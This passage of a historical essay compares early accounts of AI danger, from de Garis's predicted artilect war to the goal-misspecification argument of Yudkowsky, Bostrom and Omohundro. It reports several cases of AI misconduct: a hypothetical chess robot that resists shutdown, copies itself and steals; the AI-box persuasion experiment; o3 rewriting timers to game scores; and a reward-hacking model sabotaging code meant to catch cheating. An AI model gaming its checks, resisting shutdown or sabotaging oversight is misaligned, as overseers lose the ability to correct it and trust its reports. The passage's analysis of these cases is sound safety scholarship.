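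De Garis's favourite comparison also counts against his prediction. He said that the question of who should be the dominant species would divide this century as the question of who should own capital divided the last one. But the capitalist and communist powers aimed nuclear weapons at each other for four decades and never fought the war that people feared, although smaller wars between their allies killed millions. A standoff between Earth and an asteroid could also last without leading to all-out war.

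His best reason for thinking that it would not last is that no human army could defeat artilects once they existed, so the Terrans would have to strike before then or never. The United States faced a similar choice in the late 1940s, when it had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union was about to get it. Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking first, but the government refused. A government that is about to lose its advantage may therefore be tempted to attack, but it can resist.

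De Garis knew that the war depended on timing. He called the years between the first signs of intelligence in machines and the start of explosive growth the "climbing time". If this period lasted less than about five years, people would have no time to form camps, and the only war would be between humans and artilects. He thought ten years would be enough for the war he predicted, and expected the climb to start no earlier than 2030. If it started with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the ten years would end in 2032, and no asteroid colony exists yet. Fast progress in AI makes his war less likely but does not reduce the danger from the machines themselves.

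### Where the billions come from

De Garis used the word "gigadeath" for a war that kills billions. He estimated the toll by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. His 2008 version shows 1 million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second, and "billions" for the artilect war. He did not publish the calculation.

If deaths grow by a constant percentage each year, a rise from 1 million to 50 million over the 130 years from 1815 to 1945 means that they double every 23 years. Over the next 145 years, to 2090, the toll multiplies by 50 raised to the power 145/130, or about 79, and the war kills 3.9 billion people. If the Second World War killed 100 million, the toll doubles about every 20 years and reaches 17 billion in 2090. The United Nations expects a world population of about 10 billion then, so the higher figure is impossible.

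The result depends on a few doubtful numbers. Historians usually put the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at several million. Starting from 5 million and ending at 75 million gives about 1.5 billion deaths in 2090. The graph also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people in China in the mid-nineteenth century. That was a civil war, but a war between Cosmists and Terrans would largely be one too. The same curve gives between 0.6 and 1.8 billion deaths for a major war in 2026, while no war since 1945 has killed even a tenth of de Garis's higher figure for the Second World War.

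He was also inconsistent about how many people died for political reasons in the twentieth century. He put the number at 200 million in the draft and the 2001 essay, but at 300 million in the 2008 paper, without explaining the change. The difference is at least as large as the death toll of the Second World War. He made a different kind of mistake in the essay by extending the graph from the 200 million total, which covers a century of wars, purges and genocides rather than a single war.

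Statisticians who study wars have found a different pattern, in which sizes vary enormously but need not grow over time. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with one starting every 1.9 years on average. The smallest killed 1,000 people in battle and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million. According to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), the larger wars follow a power law with an exponent of 1.53, so a war at least ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. A war with a billion battle deaths would be sixty times as large as the Second World War and about nine times as rare.

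The computer scientist Aaron Clauset used this pattern to estimate the time until a war with a billion battle deaths. His median estimate, as reported by Nautilus, was 1,339 years, with a 5 per cent chance of less than 400, which puts the chance of such a war before 2090 below 5 per cent. Battle deaths were between a sixth and a third of all deaths in the Second World War. At that ratio, a war with a billion battle deaths would kill 3 to 6 billion people in total, which is about what de Garis predicted.

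Clauset's estimate is a better guide than the graph to past wars, but it assumes that the causes of war stay the same, and de Garis predicted a new cause. It also covers only wars between states. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* notes that civil wars differ enough from these that it is hard to say whether both kinds become large in the same way.

No graph is needed to show that a future war could kill billions. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people through famine, because smoke would block sunlight from crops. Such a war has been possible for decades. De Garis had good reason to think that weapons could kill on this scale, but this does not show that a dispute over artilects would lead anyone to use them.

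### Whether a first strike would save lives

The Terrans in de Garis's account reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than losing everyone, just as Stalin accepted 100,000 casualties for each large city his army took on the way to Berlin. This sounds reasonable if the strike works. With about 8 billion people alive, a strike that kills 5 million and permanently removes the danger saves lives on average if the chance of extinction would otherwise be above 0.06 per cent (5 million divided by 8 billion).

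But de Garis also predicted that the Cosmists would be ready and that the war would kill billions. If it killed 3 billion of 8 billion people, a low figure by his forecast, the chance of extinction without a war would have to be above 37.5 per cent for the war to save lives on average. He thought the Terrans had about an even chance of winning, and if they lost, the 5 billion survivors would still face the artilects. Taking that risk into account raises the threshold to 55 per cent. A war that killed all 8 billion people would itself cause the extinction the Terrans wanted to prevent.

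| The strike | Lowest risk of extinction that justifies it, counting people alive now | The same, counting a trillion future people as well |
|---|---|---|
| kills 5 million and always succeeds | 0.06% | 0.0005% |
| leads to a war that kills 3 billion, which the Terrans always win | 37.5% | 0.3% |
| leads to a war that kills 3 billion, which the Terrans win half the time | 55% | 0.6% |

De Garis's forecast therefore weakens the Terrans' reason to fight. A Terran leader who believed it would attack only if artilects were more likely than not to destroy humanity. The Terrans would also have reason to hesitate because de Garis thought their victory would not last. New Cosmists would try again after a few decades, and there might be several wars before they finally won. He acknowledged the absurdity of people killing almost everyone to avoid the risk that machines would do the same. When a critic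 asked why he continued his work, he replied that humanity was more likely to survive a war between humans than a decision by artilects to exterminate it. That is probably true, but the Terrans would be weighing the war against only a risk of extermination.

Counting future generations changes the calculation. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, a trillion more people would be born in under 8,000 years. Extinction would prevent all those lives, while a war that left 5 billion survivors might prevent relatively few. On this view, a war that kills 3 billion people is worth fighting to remove a 0.3 per cent risk of extinction. This reasoning could justify almost any atrocity as a way to remove a small risk of extinction. But the war could also end the human race, and anyone who counts future people has to take that risk just as seriously. If the war had a 1 per cent chance of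 doing so, the risk from artilects needed to justify it would rise from 0.3 to about 1.3 per cent.

Cosmists can do the same kind of arithmetic with their own large number. If an artilect is worth a trillion trillion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of building one is worth a million billion people, more than 100,000 times the number alive. Such arithmetic can't settle the dispute, because each side's conclusion comes from the value it assumed at the start.

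De Garis wrote that the logic of the war was relentless, but he also thought that fear would decide the matter. Frightened people do start wars that they would be wiser to avoid, and the Terrans could do so without any calculation. Such a war, however, would be a mistake that better information could prevent.

### What his audiences and the public have said

De Garis thought the war would be especially bitter because opinion was so evenly divided. According to his 2008 paper, he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might eventually choose to destroy it. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but the split was usually between 40/60 and 60/40.

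These votes are poor evidence of public opinion. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are unusual, and they voted straight after hearing a Cosmist describe how magnificent the machines would be. He did not say how large the risk was, and the vote had no consequences for the voters. He also allowed only yes or no, so anyone who wanted to wait until the machines were safe had to choose the answer that seemed less wrong.

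Pollsters have since asked similar questions. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 per cent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Five per cent wanted fast development with little regulation. In January 2025 YouGov found that 60 per cent of British adults favoured a law against developing AI smarter than people. Organisations that campaign for such limits paid for both polls, and the wording may have favoured their position. But the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign, also found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while a tenth were more excited than concerned.

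Public opinion therefore looks closer to the 10/90 split de Garis first expected than to the even split he found. This fits his guess that most people would side with the Terrans when forced to choose, but not his claim that an even split would make the war so bitter. If nine people in ten agree, they can usually get their way by voting, and the danger comes from a small group with terrible weapons, as in the asteroid story. Such a group is much less likely to cause billions of deaths than a world divided in half.

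The polls do not show how strongly people feel, either. Many of the people who want superhuman AI to be delayed also use chatbots every day. No poll has found large numbers of people who are ready to kill and die for their opinion, as a war would require.

### Threats and violence

De Garis predicted in 2008 that people would set fire to robot factories and assassinate the heads of AI companies. Something like this has begun on a very small scale. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a threat from a man who had been involved with the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 police accused a man of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatening the company's headquarters.

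A single attacker does not amount to a violent movement. Theodore Kaczynski was already sending bombs to computer scientists in the 1980s, and nobody joined him in a war. The main groups that campaign against advanced AI reject violence. De Garis had also expected political parties to form around the question before the killing started, but no major party anywhere exists to build or prevent superintelligence.

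Proposals for governments to use force are closer to de Garis's Terrans. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that countries should ban large training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He argued that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a nuclear war. The Terrans make the same calculation, but they set out to exterminate the people who build the machines, whereas Yudkowsky wanted states to act under an international agreement and destroy computers.

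A first strike seems likely to kill far fewer people if it is aimed at computers. Suppose that a raid on a data centre kills 100 people but has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 3 billion. The expected death toll is then 30 million, nearly all from the possible war, and the raid saves lives on average if it removes a risk of extinction above about 0.4 per cent. Whether the raid is worth doing therefore depends almost entirely on how the attacked country responds.

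### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

De Garis treated the threat of attack as the cause of the war, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, treated it as a way to prevent one. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state which saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival would dominate it or lose control of the machine. It would therefore sabotage the project, first with spies and secret cyberattacks that spoil the training, and if necessary by attacking power plants or data centres. Since every state can expect this, none has much to gain by racing ahead. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and advised governments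 to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but nobody knows when an AI project becomes dangerous, so a rival might strike too early or too late. Better training methods would also be as hard for spies to detect as for treaty inspectors. In the Cold War each side could retaliate after an attack, but a state that obtained superintelligence might be safe from retaliation. Like the Terrans, governments would have only a limited time in which to act.

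De Garis foresaw much of this rivalry. In 2001 he predicted that within twenty years weapons planners in Washington and Beijing would be desperate about each other's progress in intelligent machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow its military use of AI. But he put both defence ministries on the Cosmist side, because neither could risk stopping. A war between them over who has the better machine now seems more likely than the one he predicted, over whether artilects should be built at all.

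In a fictional scenario by Zweibelson, the United States and China each have a machine far more intelligent than people. In May 2030 the American machine persuades its leaders to let it run the country's defences. Within 12 hours the Chinese machine concludes that an attack is almost certain and strikes first. The two machines destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology without directly harming anyone, leaving humanity at a seventeenth-century level of technology. De Garis's Terrans and Cosmists take decades to make up their minds, but if machines make such decisions within hours, there may be nobody in a position to question a false warning. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to assess a computer warning of incoming American missiles, and he correctly decided that it was probably false.

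## What each account assumed about the machines' goals

De Garis expected people to fight because nobody could be sure what artilects would do to them. The writers who worked out the goal-misspecification argument shared that worry but treated it as an engineering problem. They thought a machine would do whatever best served the goal its makers gave it, and that the makers would probably get the goal wrong.

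Three people did most of this work. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wrote nearly a book on how to design a machine that benefits people. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, supplied the best-known example, a machine that makes paperclips. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, explained why machines with harmless goals could still do harm. Yudkowsky (2008) then wrote a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Put together, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

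1. A superintelligence could have almost any goal. Intelligence does not bring kindness with it.
2. The makers supply the goal, by stating it or by training the machine. What they supply will probably differ from what they want, because human values are complicated and hard to write down.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to stay switched on, gather resources, improve itself and stop people from changing the goal.
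4. A machine far more capable than people could get its way against them.
5. A mistake in the goal could therefore cost people everything, and they would have no chance to correct it.

Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The goal is deliberately silly, to show that intelligence alone would not lead the machine to see that its goal is a poor one. On the same premise, Bostrom also saw a hopeful possibility. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that serves humanity and has no wish to be free, since the wish for freedom is a human trait and not a part of intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he called this premise the orthogonality thesis, meaning that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

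Some people will reject the premise because they think a clever enough mind would discover what is right and then do it. But knowing what is right does not guarantee doing it, since a thief can know that stealing is wrong. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could answer moral questions better than people, insofar as those questions have answers, but he thought its designers would still have to make it care about the answers.

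The premise about power rules out some easy safeguards. Yudkowsky rejected safeguards that work only while the machine is not very clever or believes something false, because they would eventually fail. Bostrom doubted that people could confine a superintelligence to an isolated computer, since it might persuade its handlers to let it out. He cited Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment, in which Yudkowsky played the machine and tried to talk a human guard into releasing him. A couple of role-playing games are weak evidence, but a real superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

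### Why a chess robot would resist being switched off

In a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009) used the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. He thought that without very careful design it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess": it would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal.

A robot could resist being switched off without any malice. Suppose its goal is to win as many games as possible, and that it wins ten a day and would last ten years. It expects 36,500 wins if it keeps running and none if its owner unplugs it. Resisting the owner with only a 1 per cent chance of success is worth 365 wins on average, and cooperating is worth nothing. The designers could add a penalty of 1,000 wins for hurting anyone. The robot then gives in when its chance is 1 per cent, but if the chance rises to 10 per cent,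 resistance is worth 3,650 wins and the penalty is too small. The designers have to set the right penalty for every possible harm, including harms they have not thought of.

The same reasoning applies to computers, energy and money, all of which help a robot win more games. It also applies to self-improvement, since a better program would keep winning more games. Omohundro thought it was hopeless to try to prevent this by locking the robot out of its own code, because a clever robot would treat the lock as another problem to solve. If its makers gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build a second machine to run the improved program.

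Omohundro drew on economics to explain why he expected such single-minded calculation. Suppose somebody prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $100 for each move to a preferred city. After three moves he is back where he started and $300 poorer. Rivals exploit such inconsistencies when they find them, and natural selection works against those who have them. Omohundro argued that a machine that could inspect itself would remove them in advance, if the repair did not take too many resources, and would then act as if it were maximising a single score.

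This argument shows that the machine's preferences would be consistent, but not that they would be boundless. A robot could consistently want to play one decent game and then switch itself off. Omohundro allowed for this, since he used "drives" to mean tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Carl Shulman, whose suggestions Omohundro had acknowledged in the talk, pointed out another limit in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). He argued that the drives are less threatening when a machine might beat humanity but can't be confident of winning, because a lower chance of winning makes fighting less attractive. If cooperation gets the machine 60 per cent of what it wants, and fighting gets it everything or nothing, it should fight only when its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. People are therefore safest while machines are unsure of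 winning and have something to gain from cooperating.

### Machines that understand what people meant

An obvious reply is that a superintelligence would be clever enough to know that nobody wanted the Earth turned into paperclips. Yudkowsky made a version of this reply in 2001. He described a sceptic's example in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and it kills everyone by converting the whole solar system into a computer to work on it. Yudkowsky noted that the story is frightening only because the audience can see at once that this is the wrong thing to do. If engineers could give an AI the audience's understanding, it might not make the mistake. Bostrom likewise suggested asking a superintelligence to work out what people would want if they had thought about it for much longer.

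Both proposals would work only if the machine already cared about what people meant. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips could fully understand that its makers were disappointed and still keep making paperclips.

Yudkowsky therefore cared a great deal about whether a mistake was in a machine's top goal or in its lesser goals. He imagined a planet with a violent political quarrel over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, so a traffic AI that shared this aim could settle the matter by checking the facts. According to an Alignment Forum summary of his book *Creating Friendly AI*, a machine can correct errors in its lesser goals by learning more. It cannot correct an error in its top goal this way. If the designers had told the traffic AI to count only drivers' deaths, no evidence about pedestrians would lead it to slow the cars down. Yudkowsky wanted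 a design that could recover even from this kind of error, in which the machine treats its stated goal as its programmers' imperfect attempt to describe something better.

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished philosophical failures from technical ones. A programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, believing this will make everyone happy, may get the machine he intended but be wrong about what is good. That is a philosophical failure. A technical failure is a machine that does not do what its makers think it does. His example was Hibbard's 2001 proposal that machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and gestures, and take this as their basic motive. Yudkowsky thought such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

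In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered a draft of the chapter, complaining that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, which is only a way of separating a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard was right about the terminology, but Yudkowsky's objection still holds, because somebody has to choose what the machine is rewarded for however it learns, and a smile is only evidence of happiness.

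### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky had not always thought that a superintelligence needed a carefully chosen goal. At 17 he announced an essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*, to a mailing list for people interested in transcending human limits. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, described it as an attempt to show how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be. It included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two weeks later he posted the essay's definition of smartness, which covers a mind's abilities (what it finds obvious, what it can invent and what it can comprehend) but not its motives.

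Yudkowsky's position was close to Moravec's. He wanted to hurry towards beings whose purposes he thought nobody could foresee, and he trusted their intelligence to make the result worthwhile. But he did not ask people to step aside. *Singularity Analysis* (1998) lists ways that people and superintelligences might coexist, and one of his favourites was a future in which people grow ever more intelligent while copies of their earlier selves live on.

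The same list includes a superintelligence that becomes certain that all goals are worthless and stops acting. Yudkowsky gave this a moderate probability and wrote "Who cares?" beside it. If nothing has value, no choice matters, so this possibility cannot affect which choice is best. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing matters, and that if something does, one plan is worth 10 and another 5. On average the plans are worth 1 and 0.5, so the better plan is still twice as good. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument for hurrying leaves out the possibility that something does matter and the superintelligence spends its time on something else.

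By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on that possibility. The previous September he had set aside time for a small paper on friendliness, to go with a longer one about building an AI. In April he announced in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) that the small paper was now more than twice as long as the rest. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled that he had thought of the Singularity as invulnerable and too smart for anything to corrupt, even when he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete, which includes *Creating Friendly AI*.

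### The five accounts side by side

| | Source of the danger | What the machines want | Many or one | Is the outcome bad? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | self-copying technology, and small groups who know how to make it | hardly discussed | many | yes, possibly extinction | relinquishment |
| Moravec | competition for land, energy and materials | what the law builds in, and later whatever survives | many | no, children outgrow their parents | taxes, pensions and built-in law, which buy time |
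| Kurzweil | mainly misuse of biotechnology and nanotechnology | what people want, because people become the machines | many, in one civilisation | no, if people merge | fine-grained relinquishment, defences and a tolerant society |
| De Garis | war over building artilects, then the artilects | nobody can know | many | the war is terrible, but artilects would be magnificent | none that he trusted |
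| Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro | a mistake in the goal | what the makers specified, which is not quite what they meant | usually one | yes, possibly extinction | get the goal right before the machine is powerful |

Joy said the least about the machines' goals. Kaczynski, in the passage that worried Joy, set the question aside because he thought nobody could guess how machines that made their own decisions would behave. Joy quoted Moravec's plan to make robot companies "nice" by law and presented it as part of a "textbook dystopia". He listed the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories in a footnote, but he did not ask whether either set of rules could work.

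Moravec thought more about goals than the other three did, and in 1993 he came close to the misspecification argument. Besides the owner who orders a robot to "make more robots", he described factory computers that would find a plan for any goal by proving that the plan achieves it. Given enough time and a correct description of the world, he wrote, such a program will find a solution of whatever "subtlety and deviousness" the goal requires. He meant this as praise, but the same ability worried Omohundro. Moravec expected the built-in corporate law to need tuning, after which the companies would want to obey it.

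Kurzweil assumed that the machines would inherit their goals from the people they grew out of, so he needed no method for choosing goals. His account therefore depends on merger happening in time. De Garis thought that any goal could drift, because a machine that changes its own highest standards has nothing left to judge the change by.

Bostrom argued almost the reverse. A machine will protect its goal because it will see that the goal is less likely to be achieved if it comes to want something else. In the same way, somebody who loves you does not look for a way to stop loving you. Omohundro agreed, except in a few odd cases. For example, a machine might add revenge to its goals and let its enemies know, to deter them.

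Bostrom's argument implies that designers need to succeed only once but that a single failure is permanent, whereas de Garis's implies that even success will not last, because the machine's goals will drift. Bostrom noted that his argument applies to a machine with one clearly stated top goal, which people may not have, and he gave this as a reason to build machines that do. Developers have not followed this advice. They train today's systems on human writing and on examples of good and bad answers, and no line of code states the system's goal. This leaves more room for the drift de Garis described than Bostrom's design would.

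The remedies conflict too. In the contents list of his 2001 book, Yudkowsky put minus signs beside both regulation and relinquishment. Bostrom wanted superintelligence as soon as it could be developed with great care, because it could protect people from the other dangers Joy described. If nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk, the order in which they arrive matters. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20 per cent, and if nanotechnology comes first it is 28 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). But if the extra years of safety work halved the risk from superintelligence, waiting would lower the total to 19 per cent. The nanotechnology Bostrom feared has not arrived, so his reason for hurrying is weaker now than it was in 2003.

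### An obedient machine with ruthless owners

Suppose a dozen people own the only superintelligence in the world and want everybody else's land. The machine understands exactly what they mean and gets them the land.

If a machine does harm that its makers intended, its goals have not been misspecified. Better engineering would make this danger worse, since a machine that reliably does what it is told is more useful to a tyrant than one that misunderstands him. Bostrom, who helped develop the misspecification argument, also recognised this danger. He gave two ways in which a superintelligence might lack goodwill towards humanity, and one was that its creators build it to serve only themselves.

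Joy's account fits this case best, because the case resembles the second of Kaczynski's two futures, in which a small elite controls the machines. Joy usually worried about lone fanatics, but his phrase "extreme individuals" could also describe a dozen owners.

Moravec's built-in law would forbid the theft, but only if legislators had written it into the machine before the owners switched it on. His police clauses rely on other companies, but in this case there is only one machine. Kurzweil trusted machines that carry on human values, which include the owners' values. His best hope would be that falling prices put similar machines in other hands before the owners acted. De Garis set obedient machines aside because they were not artilects in his sense, so his argument about drifting goals does not cover this case.

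### Law-abiding companies in competition

In one scenario, thousands of robot companies of roughly equal strength obey every law. They buy land and energy at the market price until people cannot afford to eat.

This is the squeeze that Moravec described and Joy quoted with alarm. Omohundro's account of why machines gather resources explains the companies' behaviour well, although he expected machines to steal resources and these companies pay for them. The misspecification argument explains the result less well, because no company has a goal that its owners would call mistaken.

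The law may sometimes be badly specified, as a defender could say, because legislators wanted people to live but left that out. But legislators might also see the problem clearly and still not tax the companies, for fear that they would move to another country. The trouble then is that nobody has the power to impose the right goal, even though nobody made a mistake in writing one. Calling this misspecification too would stretch the word to cover every bad outcome, and it would no longer explain any of them.

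Shulman's point about cooperation is little comfort either, because the companies have good reason to cooperate with one another, but people who cannot work or pay have nothing to offer them. Kurzweil would expect people who had merged with machines to own and run the companies, which would leave out anyone who declined to merge. De Garis would expect the companies to obey the law only until they redesigned themselves, and frightened people to attack them before then.

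### A powerful machine with a slightly wrong goal

In the last case, a government asks the only superintelligence to reduce pain, and measures pain by what patients report. The machine could cure diseases, but drugging patients until they stop reporting pain might be quicker.

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro had this case in mind. A small mistake in a machine's goal can cause a large loss. If designers list 99 of the hundred things that people need and leave out only breathable air, a machine that uses up the air for something else could kill everyone. The harm depends on how powerful the machine is. A weak machine with the same goal would do some good and some damage, and somebody would fix it.

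Moravec's tuning depends on being able to correct mistakes. If there are thousands of companies, legislators can notice when one finds a creative interpretation of the law and correct the rest. But a single machine that nobody can overrule has to be tuned completely before anyone sees how it behaves at full strength. Kurzweil conceded that only a more intelligent AI could protect people from a hostile one, and in this case there would be no other AI.

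Joy would expect something to go wrong without being able to say what. He liked the rule that anything that can go wrong will, and his examples were bacteria that became resistant to overused antibiotics and mosquitoes that became resistant to the insecticide DDT. In both cases, living things adapted to what people did to them, rather than following instructions too literally. De Garis would not be surprised by the disaster, but he would think a machine with the right goal hardly safer, because the goal would not stay right.

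### What training has taught real systems

Omohundro's chess robot had a second weakness. It would keep an internal count of the games it had won, and if its designers gave it the goal of making that number as large as possible, it could change the number without playing chess.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found OpenAI's model o3 doing much the same in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Asked to make a program run faster, o3 rewrote the timer so that the program always appeared fast. It cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could read the code that scored it, and in under 1 per cent of its attempts at another set. After o3 had cheated, METR asked it ten times whether its method was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. o3 apparently understood what the user wanted and cheated anyway, which weakens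 the hope that a machine will behave well once it understands what people mean.

Moravec described robots that learn by repeating whatever succeeds, and he expected their many learning programs to interact in ways too complex to predict. He wanted factories to screen the robots in simulation first, because some would be dangerous to their testers. But a robot that learns from its score may learn to pass the test without learning to do the job. Tuning the laws built into companies in this way could produce companies that satisfy inspectors without obeying the laws.

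In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help write a program for catching such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

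De Garis had predicted that people would learn how a change had affected a machine's motives only from its later behaviour, and that is roughly what happened here. But engineers made the change, so the experiment doesn't show whether a machine that redesigned itself would drift in the same way. The engineers also got rid of most of the other misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, though it went on cheating. Moravec's period of tuning might therefore work if people find such side effects while they can still retrain the machine.

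## How far these accounts lost influence, and why

By about 2012 most specialists in AI risk had come to see it as a problem of machines with the wrong goals. In spring 2012 a member of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, posted *AI risk bibliography draft* for comment. It lists 82 works, from Butler's letter of 1863 to papers still in press, nearly all chosen because they analyse the danger at length. Moravec wrote two of the 24 works from 1988 to 2005, and Joy, de Garis and Kurzweil wrote one each. None of the four wrote any of the 51 works from 2007 or later.

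The list probably exaggerates the change. It records who was writing, not whom people read, and the four wrote little about the danger after 2005. The compiler also belonged to a community that grew up around Yudkowsky. The list includes Omohundro's paper on AI drives from a 2008 conference, but not de Garis's paper on the same conference's website. The compiler may have thought de Garis's 2005 book covered it.

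How later researchers used the old ideas is a better test of their influence. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviews proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines at or above human level in a wide range of tasks. It covers only machines that act in ways their makers did not intend, even when the owners mean well. The older ideas therefore appear mostly as responses to that problem, which their authors had not been addressing.

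| Writer | Where the idea appears in the review | Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | giving up research, one of five kinds of social response | not on their list of the most promising |
| Moravec | legal and economic controls; uploading | controls need machines that already have the right values; uploading may only buy time |
| Kurzweil | fostering good values; merging with machines | good values in society are not enough; merging is among the most promising ideas for the medium term |
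| de Garis | "Let them kill us" | wrong, because much about people is worth preserving |

Merger did best, although Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred uploading minds over implanting devices in living brains, because slow neurons would hold back a mind that was still partly biological. De Garis did worst, since his entry covers his Cosmist side but omits the war he predicted. Instead, Sotala and Yampolskiy take the idea of war from the economist James Miller, who suggested that a country losing the race to AGI might launch a nuclear first strike.

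Moravec remained influential longest as an authority on hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited his estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁴ operations a second, alongside Bostrom's 10¹⁷. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentioned Moravec's argument that human-level AI was feasible this century because evolution had already produced human intelligence. Specialists kept using Moravec's arguments that such machines were possible long after they had stopped discussing his reasons for welcoming them.

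### What the public remembered

Kurzweil became more famous as specialists were turning to other arguments. In 2008 he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started Singularity University, which teaches companies about fast-improving technologies. Its corporate founders included Google, Cisco and Nokia, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). In February 2011 *Time* put the Singularity on its cover and gave 2045 as the year man becomes immortal.

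Joy's essay became a set text, used for a student debate at MIT in 2009 and assigned in a course at the University of Texas at Austin in 2011. A 2017 collection on the ethics, law and governance of new technologies reprinted it. *Wired* reported in 2008 that the three technologies had not reached the level Joy's scenario required. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones cited the essay on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2020.

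James Pethokoukis reported in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that the essay was circulating on social media again in 2024, but he did not accept its argument. He wants faster economic growth and more technological optimism, and he presented the essay as an example of the gloom that he thinks holds progress back.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, offered a reason for the public appeal of these accounts in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis had retold, with machines, the Jewish and Christian story of the end of the world, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and people escape death in new bodies. Geraci, who had done fieldwork among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, thought that such books also won money and prestige for their field. He was studying how the stories served the people who told and heard them, not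 whether the machines would be built. His reading fits Kurzweil well, but it doesn't explain why specialists changed their minds, because the misspecification argument also ends in either extinction or something like paradise.

### Failed forecasts and the nanotechnology money

Failed forecasts do not explain well why the four lost influence, because the losses do not closely follow when the forecasts failed or how badly. The reading list had moved on by 2012, after the 2010 date for Moravec's household robots but well before the 2020 date for Joy's assemblers. According to Globeistan's *Techno-pipe dreams*, Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that manufacturing devices of the 2020s would make almost any product from cheap raw materials. No such devices exist, yet he has kept his audience.

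The rival argument also relied on nanotechnology. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that takes its first step towards molecular machines by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories and having the resulting proteins mixed. The lack of assemblers did not discredit that chapter, because its main claim was about goals. It did more damage to Joy's case, because he had made nanotechnology one of his three dangers.

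Even the word Joy had used for one of the technologies he feared, "nanotechnology", came to mean a branch of materials science. Drexler had an early chance to prevent this in June 1992, when he told a Senate subcommittee under Al Gore that control over matter "molecule-by-molecule" could become the basis of cleaner manufacturing, according to the historian W. Patrick McCray's *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005). Other scientists were often scornful, and one critic said, "You might as well call it nanoreligion." In the later 1990s Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, organised a more sober programme for materials, electronics and medicine. Its supporters still borrowed some of Drexler's promises. Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, for example, told Congress about manufactured objects that would repair themselves.

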